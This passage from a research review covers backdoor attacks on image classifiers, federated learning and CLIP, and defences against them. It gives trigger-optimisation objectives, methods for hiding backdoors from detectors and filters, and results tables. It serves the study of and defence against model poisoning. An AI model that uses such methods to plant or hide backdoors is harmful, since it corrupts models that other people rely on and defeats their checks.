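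Zhu and colleagues compare the two sets of features by projecting both onto random directions, sorting the results and measuring the gaps between values of the same rank. If the triggered images give 3 and 1 along some direction, and the target images give 2 and 5, the gaps after sorting are 1 and 2. This compares the groups as a whole, without forcing each triggered image to match a particular target image. Using the ordinary distance between feature vectors instead lowered ASR from 99.9% to 88.8%.

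Their tests suggest that the tuned trigger contributes more to the attack success rate than the alignment does. With a fixed trigger, SPA reached only 68.1%, about the same as the 67.0% of an ordinary attack that trained on the target label. Tuning the trigger raised SPA to 94.4%, and adding the second term raised it to 99.9%. The alignment may still help hide the attack. In a durability test with three malicious clients, SPA stayed above 90% for more than 900 rounds after the attack, but A3FL lasted comparably well.

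**DOPA.** Qin, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DOPA*, come closest to forecasting what honest clients do. They start from the fact that the clients' models move in different directions, because the clients have different data and training settings. The attacker makes several copies of the global model and trains each on a different part of its own data, with a different learning rate. The trigger then has to work on all the copies:

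$$\min_r\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell(f_{\theta_k}(x\oplus r),t)\big].$$

Here $\theta_k$ are the weights of the $k$th simulated client. Unlike A3FL's simulated model, these copies train on the ordinary task using only data without the trigger.

At each step, the attacker computes one gradient per copy and combines them. The step is larger when the gradients agree. Qin and colleagues measure agreement by averaging the cosine similarity over all pairs, counting negative values as zero. For example, three copies with pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and −0.3 have an agreement of 0.5, which makes the step 1.5 times its normal size if the acceleration setting is 1. Qin and colleagues also give more weight to copies on which the trigger already works well. This seems at odds with the aim of a trigger that works everywhere, since the copies on which it works worst have the least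 effect on how it changes.

DOPA's advantage was largest when the data were very unevenly spread, with most clients holding images from only a few classes. With one malicious client, which the server would select about five times in 50 rounds, DOPA's ASR was close to 100%, compared with 17.0% for A3FL. Computing the trigger for one round took 61 seconds instead of 179. After the 50 rounds, DOPA's ASR stayed close to 100% for up to 2,000 rounds against several defences.

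The figure for A3FL is hard to reconcile with the original paper. Zhang and colleagues reported more than 60% with one compromised client, slightly more uneven data and a server that limited the size of updates. Qin and colleagues measured only 13.3% with such a server, but they gave the attacker half as many rounds and measured ASR just after the attack had ended, which could explain part of the difference. The main comparison also doesn't test the simulated clients separately from the rest of the method, so it can't show that DOPA works because of the variety of learning rates.

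### A backdoor that appears after fine-tuning

An attacker who publishes a model faces a similar problem, because people who buy or download it often fine-tune it on their own data. In *Dormant Backdoor* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues describe a trigger that does almost nothing in the published model and starts to work only when a victim fine-tunes the model. A buyer who tests for backdoors before fine-tuning should therefore find none.

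The attacker doesn't have the victim's data, so the method simulates a few steps of fine-tuning on a public substitute dataset. If $\theta$ are the weights to publish, $\theta'$ the weights after the simulated steps and $\theta_c$ those of the original clean model, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta,\,r}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(f_{\theta'}(x\oplus r),t)+\lambda_u\,\ell(f_{\theta'}(x),y)+\lambda_s\,D\big(f_{\theta_c}(x),f_\theta(x)\big)\big].$$

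With the first two terms, the attacker optimizes for a working trigger and good clean accuracy after fine-tuning. In the third, $D$ measures how much the published model's probabilities differ from the clean model's. Because $\theta'$ depends on $\theta$, the attacker can adjust the published weights to change what fine-tuning will do to them. A malicious client in federated learning can't control the other clients' starting point in this way.

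Li and colleagues built the attack on CLIP with ImageNet as the substitute dataset, then fine-tuned the model on five other datasets with 16 images per class. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) before and after fine-tuning, with a fixed patch for comparison.

| Victim's dataset | Dormant Backdoor, before | Dormant Backdoor, after | Fixed patch, before | Fixed patch, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
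| Caltech101 (objects) | 0.1% | 99.2% | 91.2% | 4.5% |
| Flowers102 | 0.1% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 20.6% |
| Food101 | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 40.2% |
| OxfordPets | 0.1% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 57.0% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 0.2% | 99.7% | 97.9% | 63.6% |

Clean accuracy after fine-tuning was at most 1.8 percentage points below that of a clean model. BadCLIP, an earlier attack designed for CLIP, kept an attack success rate of 74% to 98% after fine-tuning.

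The simulation seems to matter more for keeping the backdoor hidden than for making it last. When Li and colleagues left it out, ASR after fine-tuning was still 94.3%, but ASR before fine-tuning rose from 0.3% to 85.0%. Removing the third term raised ASR before fine-tuning to 99.2%, which is surprising because that term compares the two models only on clean images. Nothing in the printed objective penalises a trigger for working before fine-tuning, so either close imitation on clean images is enough to prevent this, or the actual training also compared the models on triggered images.

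Li and colleagues say the attack needs no knowledge of the victim's task, but it does need a target class that the victim will use. In the experiments, this was the first class of each dataset. They argue that a concept such as "dog" has similar features in every dataset, but this similarity helps only if the victim's classes include dogs.

The attack also worked when the victim changed how it trained the model. ASR stayed above 94% across five fine-tuning methods, three optimisers, and learning rates from a tenth to ten times the default. The default scores in this test match those from an easier setting, where the attacker built the backdoor with half of Caltech101's classes and the victim fine-tuned on the other half. The test therefore doesn't establish how well the forecast holds when both the dataset and the training method differ from what the attacker simulated.

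## Where do attacks that anticipate training fail?

A trigger that has to survive later training can fail when that training differs from what the attacker expected. Pang and colleagues tested two such differences in their benchmark. In one test, the victim fine-tuned more of the model, and in the other, the victim moved it to a new dataset.

### Fine-tuning and new datasets

The first test used the faint 3×3 trigger on CIFAR-10. The victim retrained either the classifier at the end of the model or the whole model on the same dataset. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR).

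| Attack | No fine-tuning | Classifier only | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (fixed) | 72.4% | 72.3% | 30.4% |
| TrojanNN (partly tuned) | 91.5% | 89.6% | 27.1% |
| Reflection attack | 79.2% | 77.0% | 12.4% |
| Latent Backdoor (partly tuned) | 100% | 100% | 95.3% |
| IMC (jointly tuned) | 100% | 99.9% | 88.7% |

Retraining only the classifier did little to weaken the attacks, because the trigger still produced the same features. When the classifier was replaced with a support vector machine or a random forest, BadNets and TrojanNN lost 6 to 10 points, while Latent Backdoor and IMC lost almost nothing. Retraining the whole model moved TrojanNN from 19 points above the fixed patch to slightly below it. TrojanNN's pattern is tailored to particular neurons, and full fine-tuning changes the weights that lead to them.

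Latent Backdoor survived best, although its trigger is only partly tuned, so the aim of the tuning seems to matter more here than the amount. Latent Backdoor relies on the link between the target class's features and its label, and a victim who fine-tunes on clean images of that class keeps strengthening this link.

The ranking changed completely when the dataset changed. In the second test, the attacker used an opaque 3×3 trigger to build the backdoor on the ten-class ImageNet subset, and the victim adapted the model to CIFAR-10.

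| Attack | ImageNet subset | After moving to CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 90.0% | 77.0% |
| TrojanNN | 95.2% | 26.9% |
| Reflection attack | 94.6% | 11.0% |
| Latent Backdoor | 97.4% | 10.0% |
| IMC | 98.4% | 14.3% |

Only the fixed patch kept most of its effect, while Latent Backdoor fell to chance. In the opposite direction, from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, most attacks failed, and TrojanNN scored 7.8%. Pang and colleagues suggest that a model trained on complex images still extracts useful features from simple ones, so it passes on the trigger's signal, whereas a model trained on simple images doesn't generalise to complex ones.

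They attribute the reversed ranking to overfitting. To reach the highest ASR, the trigger and the model may have to fit the training data so closely that the attack no longer works on other data. This is a conjecture, and their figures only partly support it. BadNets started with the lowest ASR and transferred best, but among the other four attacks a lower starting ASR didn't predict better transfer. For example, the reflection attack started slightly below TrojanNN and ended 16 points further below it.

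These attacks may also fail because of the target class. Latent Backdoor targets the features of one class in the attacker's data, and those features may lead to a different label, or to none in particular, once the victim trains on other classes. The attack survived transfer in Yao and colleagues' 2019 tests, where the attacker had images of a class that the victim would later use. Dormant Backdoor, which also needs a target class from the victim's task, kept working on new datasets too.

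Several experiments could separate the two explanations. One would move the three versions of BadNets, with fixed, partly tuned and jointly tuned triggers, to a new dataset after matching their starting ASRs. If tuning causes overfitting, the jointly tuned version's ASR should fall the most. Another would tune a trigger on two datasets and test it on a third. If overfitting is the problem, the extra variety should help the trigger transfer. A third would record every class that the model assigns to triggered images. If most of them go to a single wrong class, the trigger still works but no longer produces the class the attacker chose.

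### A filter for unusually uniform changes

In federated learning, the server can also act in ways the attacker didn't anticipate. A3FL is designed for a global model that has learned to ignore the trigger, but a server can instead weaken suspicious updates before averaging them. Obioma, Sun and Mustafa (2025) built a defence of this kind, called FeRA, in *Defending the Edge*.

The server keeps 64 test images and runs them through the current global model and through every model that a client returns. For client $i$, let $\Delta_i$ be the table of differences between the two models' activations just before the output layer, with one row per image. FeRA computes two scores from it:

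$$\sigma_i=\lambda_{\max}\big(\mathrm{Cov}(\Delta_i)\big),\qquad \delta_i=\lVert\Delta_i\rVert_F.$$

$\sigma$ is the variance of the changes along the direction in which they vary most, and $\delta$ is their overall size. Suppose there are only four images and one activation. An honest client changes that activation by 2, −1, 0 and −1, so its $\sigma$ is 2 and its $\delta$ is about 2.4. A malicious client changes it much more uniformly, by 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, so its $\sigma$ is less than 0.01 and its $\delta$ is about 1.

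FeRA's first filter flags a client if its combined score is in the lower half for that round, its weights are less similar to the global model's than those of most clients, and it is in the top 40% for similarity to some other client. A second filter flags clients whose $\sigma$ is far above the median. Some flagged updates will come from honest clients, so the server multiplies each one by 0.1 instead of discarding it. The first filter would flag about one honest client in ten if its three conditions were independent.

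Obioma and colleagues reason that a backdoor has to send triggered images to the same small region of feature space round after round, while honest clients' varied data change the features in many directions. In their measurements, the five largest eigenvalues, which measure the variance along the five main directions, were on average 68% lower for malicious clients. However, the server's 64 images carry no trigger, so FeRA doesn't measure that region directly. A well-tuned trigger might also lower both scores because the model needs little further training to respond to it.

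The A3FL paper tests its attack on CIFAR-10 with moderately uneven data. DeepSight groups clients by the similarity of their updates and outputs, and Robust Learning Rate reverses the update for weights on which clients disagree.

| Defence | A3FL's ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.47% | 86.36% |
| DeepSight | 91.85% | 80.84% |
| Robust Learning Rate | 92.36% | 75.26% |
| FeRA | 1.26% | 84.26% |

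Another table in the paper reports an ASR of 1.05% for FeRA at the same level of data skew, with a clean accuracy of 89.63%. The ASR is very low in both tables, but the gap between their clean accuracies makes it unclear how much the defence reduces clean accuracy.

Anticipate, a 2022 attack, forecasts later training by simulating other clients' future updates. It passed FeRA's uniformity filter and kept an attack success rate of 95.53%. Adding FeRA's second filter reduced the rate to 1.84%, because the attack relied on unusually large changes. Either filter alone would therefore miss some attacks.

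FeRA's effectiveness also depends on where the server measures activations. Against Neurotoxin, a fixed-trigger attack, measuring just before the output left an ASR of 1.35%. Measuring in the middle of the network left 10.63%, and combining early, middle and late layers left 92.84%. Obioma and colleagues found the defence weaker on shallow networks, where ASR ranged from 4.26% to 15.26%. When an attacker limited the size of malicious updates and imitated the direction of honest ones, ASR reached 10.92% on CIFAR-10. That attacker used a fixed trigger, and tuning the trigger against FeRA's own scores would be a harder test.

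### Training the model to ignore the patch

*FedBAP* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has the clients remove the backdoor through training. Once the global model has partly converged, each client uses gradients to search for the smallest patch that makes the model output a single class. The server averages the masks that mark where these patches lie and keeps the positions with an average of at least 0.5. Each client then finds a pattern inside this shared mask that changes the model's features as much as possible, adds it to some of its images, and trains on them with their true labels. The server strengthens this training when its loss falls.

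This resembles the unlearning that A3FL simulates. Yet FedBAP cut A3FL's average attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 2.40%, and clean accuracy rose from 86.18% to 89.29%. On CIFAR-100, ASR fell from 100% to 2.55%.

A3FL's forecast may fail here because it covers only a few steps of unlearning, while FedBAP's clients repeat the unlearning every round with increasing strength. A test with a fixed patch supports this explanation, as ASR was 97.28% without the adjustment in strength and 1.55% with the full defence. Replacing the computed pattern with a random one in the same position gave an ASR of 2.25%, so the pattern's position and the strength of the training mattered much more than the exact pattern. FLIP, an earlier defence that also trains on reconstructed triggers, reduced BadNets' ASR to 4.37% but left A3FL's at 100%.

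Yan and colleagues tested only three attacks, and their mask search favours small patches. It might miss a faint trigger that covers the whole image, like those IBA's generator can produce.

### Client differences, malicious clients and durability

An attacker whose images differ from everyone else's has a poorer basis for tuning the trigger. With one compromised client and a server that limited the size of updates, A3FL's attack success rate fell from almost 100% to a little above 60% when the data were spread much more unevenly across clients than in the main tests. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the gap between the attacker's images and the overall distribution.

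But uneven data also makes honest clients look more unusual, which helps malicious ones blend in. Across eight attacks, the average ASR against FeRA was 1.47% with evenly spread data and 7.63% with the most uneven data. BadNets, a blended trigger and IBA caused most of that increase, while A3FL reached only 2.05%. An attacker may therefore lose as much from a worse forecast as it gains from blending in.

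The share of malicious clients matters more. As Yan and colleagues raised it from 10% to 40%, most of the defences they compared got worse. FedBAP kept A3FL's ASR below 6%, but only after they tripled the setting that controls how quickly the defence gets stronger. With 40% malicious clients, the backdoor came back during training when this setting was below 3. At 3, ASR stayed under 5%, but at 4 clean accuracy dropped noticeably. A server operator would have to find this narrow range without knowing which attack was under way or how many clients were malicious.

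Defences also affect how long a backdoor lasts after the malicious clients leave. In a test with five compromised clients against the Robust Learning Rate defence, A3FL still had an attack success rate of 62.37% 1,000 rounds after those clients left, while the four other attacks each fell below 50% in fewer than 150 rounds.

A filter has to catch A3FL's updates consistently, because accepting even one may do lasting damage. Krum, an older defence, uses only one client's update per round, the one closest to the others. In a 100-round test by Zhang and colleagues, Krum rarely chose a malicious client that used a tuned trigger. Once it had chosen one of A3FL's, ASR quickly rose to 100% and the backdoor lasted. F3BA's ASR reached about 80% after its first selection and then declined rapidly.

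Durability figures from different papers are hard to compare. Dao and colleagues found that the results of attacks that manipulate model updates depend heavily on whether the malicious clients share one dataset, because sharing changes the overall proportion of poisoned examples. Most earlier papers ignored this choice, and their levels of data skew also differed.

### Why fast learning can expose a backdoor

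Networks often learn a backdoor earlier in training than they learn the ordinary task. All triggered images share a pattern and a label, so their gradients point in similar directions and add up. The gradients from 100 images, each of length 1, sum to a length of 100 if they point in the same direction, but only about 10 if their directions are random and independent.

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) measured this effect by adding a shortcut branch to a network and comparing its gradients with those of the original branch. At the start of training, the two branches had gradients of about the same size on both clean and poisoned images. Within six passes through the data, the shortcut's gradients on poisoned images were more than 20 times as large as the original branch's for BadNets, and more than 1,000 times as large for two attacks that leave labels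 unchanged. On clean images, the ratio stayed near 1.

A defender who holds the training data can exploit this. Anti-Backdoor Learning, a 2021 method described in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, picks out the images whose loss falls unusually fast in the first epochs and later trains the model to unlearn them. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) repeats the selection. It keeps the half of the data with the lowest loss, trains the model to do badly on the other half, and selects again, so the share of poisoned images in the kept half rises each round. The defender uses the resulting model, which has a very strong backdoor, to identify poisoned images and then trains a clean model on the rest.

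Attackers can hide the early drop in loss on poisoned images. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* found a rapid drop only when the attack had a single target class. With ten target classes, the loss on poisoned images was higher than on clean ones. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) found that cover samples, which carry the trigger but keep their true labels, also stop poisoned images from consistently reaching a low loss early. Both methods make the backdoor harder to learn, so the attacker loses some of the learning speed that would help establish the backdoor.

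Loss is only one number per image. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, looked for more detailed differences using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;T)=\sum_{x,u}p(x,u)\log\frac{p(x,u)}{p(x)\,p(u)}.$$

Here $X$ is the input image, $T$ is the activation vector in the last hidden layer, and $x$ and $u$ are their possible values. If 10% of images carry a trigger, for example, the uncertainty about whether a given image has one is 0.325 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and the activations can't hold more information about it than that. In information-bottleneck theory, activations first gain information about the input and then lose whatever doesn't help predict the label. The researchers added noise to the activations because $I(X;T)$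 would otherwise stay constant throughout training.

They compared the target class with other classes and found different patterns for different attacks:

| Attack | Information about triggered images |
|---|---|
| BadNets | Rises quickly and stays above that for clean images |
| Blend (faint overlay) | Falls almost to zero |
| WaNet (warped image) | Follows clean images early on, then falls moderately |
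| Label-Consistent (correct labels) | Ends below that for clean images |

Liu and colleagues suggest that with BadNets, the network keeps the image's original content as well as the patch. A blended trigger disturbs the whole image, and the network eventually keeps little except the trigger. With BadNets, the target class as a whole also held more information than the other classes, entirely because of its triggered images. When Liu and colleagues reduced the poisoned share from 10% to 1%, this difference almost disappeared. A defender who monitors only class averages could therefore miss an attack that uses little poisoned data.

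They also combined the differences into a stealth score, where a lower value means the target class behaves more like the clean classes. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, BadNets scored 0.28 and the other attacks between 0.40 and 0.55. The researchers go too far in concluding that a visible patch can be well hidden inside the model. In their own plots, BadNets images quickly formed a separate cluster, which other detection methods could find. The Label-Consistent attack scored lower than BadNets in the two other settings, although it used a different poisoning rate. Computing the score requires knowing which images are poisoned, so a defender couldn't use it directly to find them.

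None of the six attacks in that study tunes its trigger by gradient, so how tuning changes these patterns is an open question. Tuning could make the early drop in loss more obvious, since a tuned trigger often suits the model before backdoor training starts. Diffusion models learned TooBad's tuned trigger, for instance, in far fewer epochs than the triggers of earlier attacks. The drop would be harder to notice in federated learning, because the poisoned images stay on the malicious clients and the server receives only model updates.

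### What the attacks take for granted

Attacks that anticipate training need data that resembles what other people will train on, from either the malicious clients or a public dataset. An attacker who publishes a model must also choose a target class that will still be relevant to the victim's task. Latent Backdoor may have failed on CIFAR-10 because its target class did not meet this requirement.

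The optimiser seems easier to predict. Dormant Backdoor survived changes to the victim's optimiser and learning rate, although its designers chose which changes to test.

Defences are harder to forecast because the server can change them without telling the clients. A3FL's simulated unlearning prepares the trigger for a model that resists it, but doesn't disguise the malicious client's update from a filter such as FeRA. An attacker could add FeRA's scores to the objective, but would have to know or guess that the server uses them.

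Attacks in federated learning also rely on repeated access to a model that changes slowly. Zhang and colleagues normally started A3FL late in training, when the next global model was likely to resemble the current one. A single malicious client with a 10% chance of being selected each round would take part about ten times in their 100-round attack and could retune the trigger each time. In a ten-round attack, it would have a 35% chance of never being selected. Using several malicious clients makes it more likely that at least one is selected, but they have to share each new trigger. An attacker who publishes a model or a poisoned dataset usually has to choose the trigger once, and can correct a bad forecast only if the victim later reveals the trained model.

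## Do defences catch tuned triggers?

A defender may have the training data, the finished model, or only the inputs users send to the model. A federated server usually sees only model updates, so it relies on filters such as FeRA. Tuning a trigger makes some defences less effective and others more effective. Pang and colleagues provide the clearest comparison because they ran the same defences against fixed, partly tuned and jointly tuned triggers. Their defence tests, last revised in 2022, used an opaque 3×3 trigger on CIFAR-10.

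### Searching a model for its trigger

A defender who has the finished model and some clean images can search for a pattern that sends every image to one class, then check whether that pattern is suspiciously small. This is trigger inversion. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, introduced the version that most later methods build on. For each class $t$, they solve

$$\min_{m,\,p}\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell\big(f_\theta((1-m)\odot x+m\odot p),\,t\big)\big]+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1.$$

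Here the mask can take any value between 0 and 1, so gradient steps can adjust it along with the pattern. The last term adds up the mask's entries, which keeps the change small. The defender adjusts $\lambda$ during the search so that the pattern works on more than 99% of the images.

Reaching an ordinary class usually takes a large change, because the images need that class's features. Reaching a backdoored class takes no more than the trigger. Wang and colleagues therefore compare the mask sizes $s_t$ across classes, using the median size $\tilde s$:

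$$\text{score}_t=\frac{|s_t-\tilde s|}{1.4826\;\mathrm{median}_k\,|s_k-\tilde s|}.$$

The defence flags a class if its mask is unusually small and its score is above 2. The score is the distance between the class's mask size and the median size, divided by 1.48 times the median of those distances across all classes. Suppose five classes need masks of size 10, 70, 80, 90 and 100. The median size is 80 and the median distance from it is 10, so the first class scores 70/14.8, or 4.7. If that class had needed a mask of size 55, it would have scored 1.7 and would not have been flagged.

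In the 2019 tests, four models with fixed patches and two with TrojanNN triggers all scored above 3, and clean versions of the models scored below 2. The search took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours for a model that recognised 1,283 faces. Dropping unpromising classes early cut the time for that model to 1.3 hours. The full search of the same model also flagged 23 classes that had no backdoor.

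For the fixed patches, the recovered patterns appeared in the right place and were mostly of similar size. The patterns recovered for TrojanNN's triggers were in the wrong place and much smaller than the originals, with mask sizes of 311 instead of 3,481 for a square and 574 instead of 3,598 for a watermark. Wang and colleagues explain that exciting chosen neurons also affects others, so many different patterns can set off the backdoor, and the search finds the smallest.

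This mismatch made TrojanNN models harder to repair. Pruning the 30% of neurons that responded most to the recovered pattern cut that pattern's ASR to 10.1%, but the original trigger's ASR was still 87.3%. The same amount of pruning almost completely stopped a fixed patch from working on a traffic-sign model.

Retraining worked better. Wang and colleagues trained each model briefly on images that carried the recovered pattern and their correct labels, which lowered the original trigger's ASR to 6.7% or less in all six models. Training on clean images alone lowered the ASR of the two TrojanNN triggers to 10.9% and 0%, but left that of every fixed patch above 93%. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to TrojanNN changing a few specific neurons, while BadNets changed every layer. The results in *TrojanZoo* fit this explanation, because both attacks there retrained the model in a similar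 way and fine-tuning the whole model weakened them about equally.

### Why joint tuning lowers the score

Pang and colleagues compared Neural Cleanse with ABS, a defence that stimulates neurons and looks for any that strongly raise the output for only one class. ABS then computes an input pattern that excites such a neuron while leaving the others close to normal, much as TrojanNN computes its trigger.

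The table gives both defences' scores for the target class and the size of the mask that Neural Cleanse recovered. The true mask had a size of 9. An overlap of 1 would mean that the recovered mask covered exactly the same pixels as the true mask.

| Attack | Neural Cleanse score | Recovered mask size | Overlap with true mask | ABS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (fixed) | 3.08 | 5.0 | 0.55 | 3.02 |
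| TrojanNN (partly tuned) | 2.69 | 4.7 | 0.70 | 4.16 |
| Latent Backdoor (partly tuned) | 2.12 | 7.5 | 0.21 | 2.88 |
| IMC (jointly tuned) | 1.66 | 8.6 | 0.13 | 3.15 |

IMC's average score is below the threshold of 2, so Neural Cleanse would usually miss it. Pang and colleagues suggest that joint tuning evades detection because it distorts the model less. The mask sizes are consistent with this explanation. A model trained on a fixed patch seems to respond to part of the patch, so changing about five pixels' worth is enough. IMC's backdoor needs a change almost as large as the real trigger, which makes the target class stand out less.

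ABS gave all four attacks scores above 2. TrojanNN scored highest, as expected for an attack built around a few chosen neurons, but its scores varied widely between models. The main comparison gives no scores for clean models, so it doesn't show how many false alarms ABS would raise.

### What makes inversion succeed or fail

Inversion can fail even when a small trigger exists, because the gradient search may never reach it. *Gradient Shaping* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the GRASP attack, studies when this happens. For each triggered image, it measures the smallest change to the trigger's pixels that stops the backdoor from working. It calls the average of these changes the trigger effective radius. A small radius means the model's output changes sharply close to the trigger.

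They compared the radius with how well Neural Cleanse detected ten attacks on CIFAR-10. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing. Attacks with a larger radius were easier to detect, and the radius accounted for about 60% of the variation between attacks.

Gradient descent uses only the local slope, so a search for the trigger can fail if it starts in the wrong place. Suppose a pattern has one adjustable value between 0 and 1, and the slope leads to the trigger only from inside an interval of width 0.4. A random starting point then has a 40% chance of success, and ten starts will almost certainly find the trigger. If the interval is only 0.04 wide, ten starts succeed about a third of the time, and a step of 0.05 can jump over the interval. Zhu and colleagues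 prove a result of this kind for simple one-dimensional functions. They also show that, for one class of higher-dimensional functions, the search converges faster when the output changes slowly near the trigger.

A backdoor can have a high attack success rate (ASR) even if its trigger has a small radius, meaning that it tolerates little change. Trigger inversion works well partly because common attacks happen to produce triggers that tolerate some change, so it may not work as well on future attacks.

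Zhu and colleagues also tested four inversion methods against BadNets and IMC on three datasets. IMC was harder to detect in all twelve comparisons, with AUC 4 to 20 points lower. This supports *TrojanZoo*'s ranking, but the exact figures are doubtful. The paper describes only two backdoored and two clean models for each network and dataset. With so few models, AUC would change only in steps of 12.5 points, yet the paper reports values such as 68.0% and 79.9%.

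### A smoother search

Better optimisation can recover some triggers that Neural Cleanse misses. Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, traced many of its failures to the product of mask and pattern in its objective. With $x'$ as the changed image, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_p\,\ell=m\odot\nabla_{x'}\ell,\qquad \nabla_m\,\ell=(p-x)\odot\nabla_{x'}\ell.$$

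If a pixel's mask value falls to 0.01, its pattern receives only 1% of the gradient and almost stops improving. If the pattern matches the image at that pixel, the mask receives no gradient. The search can therefore settle on a poor solution, typically one with small changes spread over many pixels.

Tao and colleagues removed the mask. They gave each pixel one variable for brightening, $b^+$, and one for darkening, $b^-$:

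$$x'=\mathrm{clip}\Big(x+\tfrac{c}{2}\big[\tanh(b^+)+1\big]-\tfrac{c}{2}\big[\tanh(b^-)+1\big]\Big),$$

where $c$ is the maximum pixel value and clip keeps the result within the valid range. When $b^+$ is −3, the pixel brightens by about 0.25% of the range, and when it is 3, by about 99.75%. The curve is nearly flat at both ends, so most pixels settle at either no change or full change. A second term penalises the total change.

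On a clean CIFAR-10 model, Neural Cleanse changed 725 pixels to make the model classify planes as dogs and succeeded 66% of the time. The new search changed 39 pixels and succeeded 83% of the time. The new search also detected the warping attack WaNet, giving WaNet models on four datasets scores between 2.25 and 3.15, compared with 1.03 to 1.74 from Neural Cleanse.

WaNet doesn't tune its trigger by gradient. For tuned triggers, the best evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues, who included this search among their four inversion methods. On CIFAR-10, it raised detection AUC from 68.0% to 79.8% for IMC and from 79.9% to 91.8% for BadNets. Both gains were about equal, so IMC's joint tuning kept its advantage of about 12 points.

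### Mixing inputs

STRIP checks inputs while the model is in use. The defender blends an incoming image with clean images and measures the entropy of the model's predictions:

$$H=-\sum_k q_k\log q_k,$$

where $q_k$ is the probability of class $k$. A blend of two ordinary images should confuse the model. If it gives two classes a probability of 50% each, the entropy is 0.69. A strong trigger still produces the target class in the blend, and a prediction of 99% for one class and 1% for another has an entropy of only 0.06. STRIP therefore flags images whose blends have unusually low entropy.

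Pang and colleagues set the threshold so that STRIP wrongly flagged 5% of clean images. It then detected 7% of images with the BadNets patch, barely more than random flagging would. Detection rose to 13% for TrojanNN, 91% for Latent Backdoor and 99% for IMC. STRIP's blending makes the trigger fainter. Latent Backdoor and IMC were also the two attacks that best tolerated transparent triggers, so the strength that makes their triggers effective also makes them easier for STRIP to detect.

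This tolerance also suggests that IMC doesn't evade Neural Cleanse by having a small effective radius. More likely, the search can find a working pattern for IMC, but the pattern is too large to look suspicious.

The low figure for BadNets doesn't hold in every experiment. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, ran STRIP on CIFAR-10 training images. It caught 90.2% of the images with a BadNets patch and wrongly flagged 10.2% of the clean ones. The networks, patches or training methods must also matter, because the higher false-alarm rate can't explain such a large difference in detection. STRIP may work well even when the trigger isn't tuned.

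Joint tuning does not always make a trigger easier for STRIP to catch. In the same tests, STRIP caught only 0.8% of images from the jointly tuned Input-Aware attack. Unlike IMC, which uses a single pattern, Input-Aware ties each trigger to one image, so blending in a second image probably breaks the match between trigger and image.

Another defence passes each input through an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. This tends to blur the trigger. In *TrojanZoo*, it lowered the ASR of BadNets by 6 points, TrojanNN by 37, Latent Backdoor by 43 and IMC by 16. Tuned patterns may depend more on exact pixel values, which blurring destroys. The defence also lowered clean accuracy by about 11 points.

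### Pruning and retraining

A defender can also try to remove a possible backdoor without first detecting it. Fine-Pruning assumes that the attack uses spare capacity in the network. The defender runs clean images through the model, removes the neurons that rarely activate, and fine-tunes the remaining network.

Adversarial retraining treats triggered images as a kind of adversarial example. At each step, the defender computes a small perturbation $\delta$ that makes each image as hard as possible for the model, then trains on the result with the correct label $y$:

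$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

The limit $\epsilon$ keeps the perturbation small. The model learns to give the same answer throughout the neighbourhood of each image.

| Attack | ASR before | After Fine-Pruning | After adversarial retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.3% | 10.4% | 10.1% |
| TrojanNN | 99.9% | 13.4% | 10.3% |
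| Latent Backdoor | 100% | 72.4% | 9.9% |
| IMC | 100% | 73.1% | 10.3% |

Fine-Pruning reduced TrojanNN's attack success rate by 86.5 points but IMC's by only 26.9. Pang and colleagues explain that TrojanNN relies on selected neurons, while Latent Backdoor and IMC optimise over all of them, so pruning inactive neurons weakens these two attacks less. But when they discuss ABS, they describe the triggers of Latent Backdoor and IMC as embedded in a few neurons. The two explanations conflict unless at least one is qualified.

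Fine-tuning may account for much of the difference. In the test with faint triggers, fine-tuning alone weakened BadNets and TrojanNN far more than Latent Backdoor and IMC. Pruning appears to weaken all four attacks somewhat further, without changing which ones still work.

Adversarial retraining reduced every attack's success rate to about chance. It doesn't depend on finding the trigger or on which neurons the backdoor uses, so tuning the trigger didn't protect the attack. It is less clear why retraining works against an opaque patch, which changes pixels far more than the small perturbations used in training. *Progressive Backdoor Erasing* found that adversarial examples for a backdoored model resemble triggered images. If that holds here, training on them with correct labels would partly remove the backdoor.

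Adversarial retraining lowered clean accuracy by about 11 points, even on a model with no backdoor, while Fine-Pruning lowered it by less than half a point. Few owners would accept an 11-point loss without good evidence of a backdoor. Adversarial retraining also took about 4.7 hours per model, compared with 35 minutes for Fine-Pruning.

Attacks tuned against a known defence often weaken it, so these results may not hold for an attacker who knows which defence to expect.

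### Newer ways to repair a model

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, the paper that introduced an attack called Grond, tested newer repairs on earlier attacks. To see why repairs work, they measured how strongly each neuron responds to the trigger:

$$\text{TAC}_n=\mathbb{E}_x\,\big\lVert a_n(x)-a_n(\tilde x)\big\rVert_2.$$

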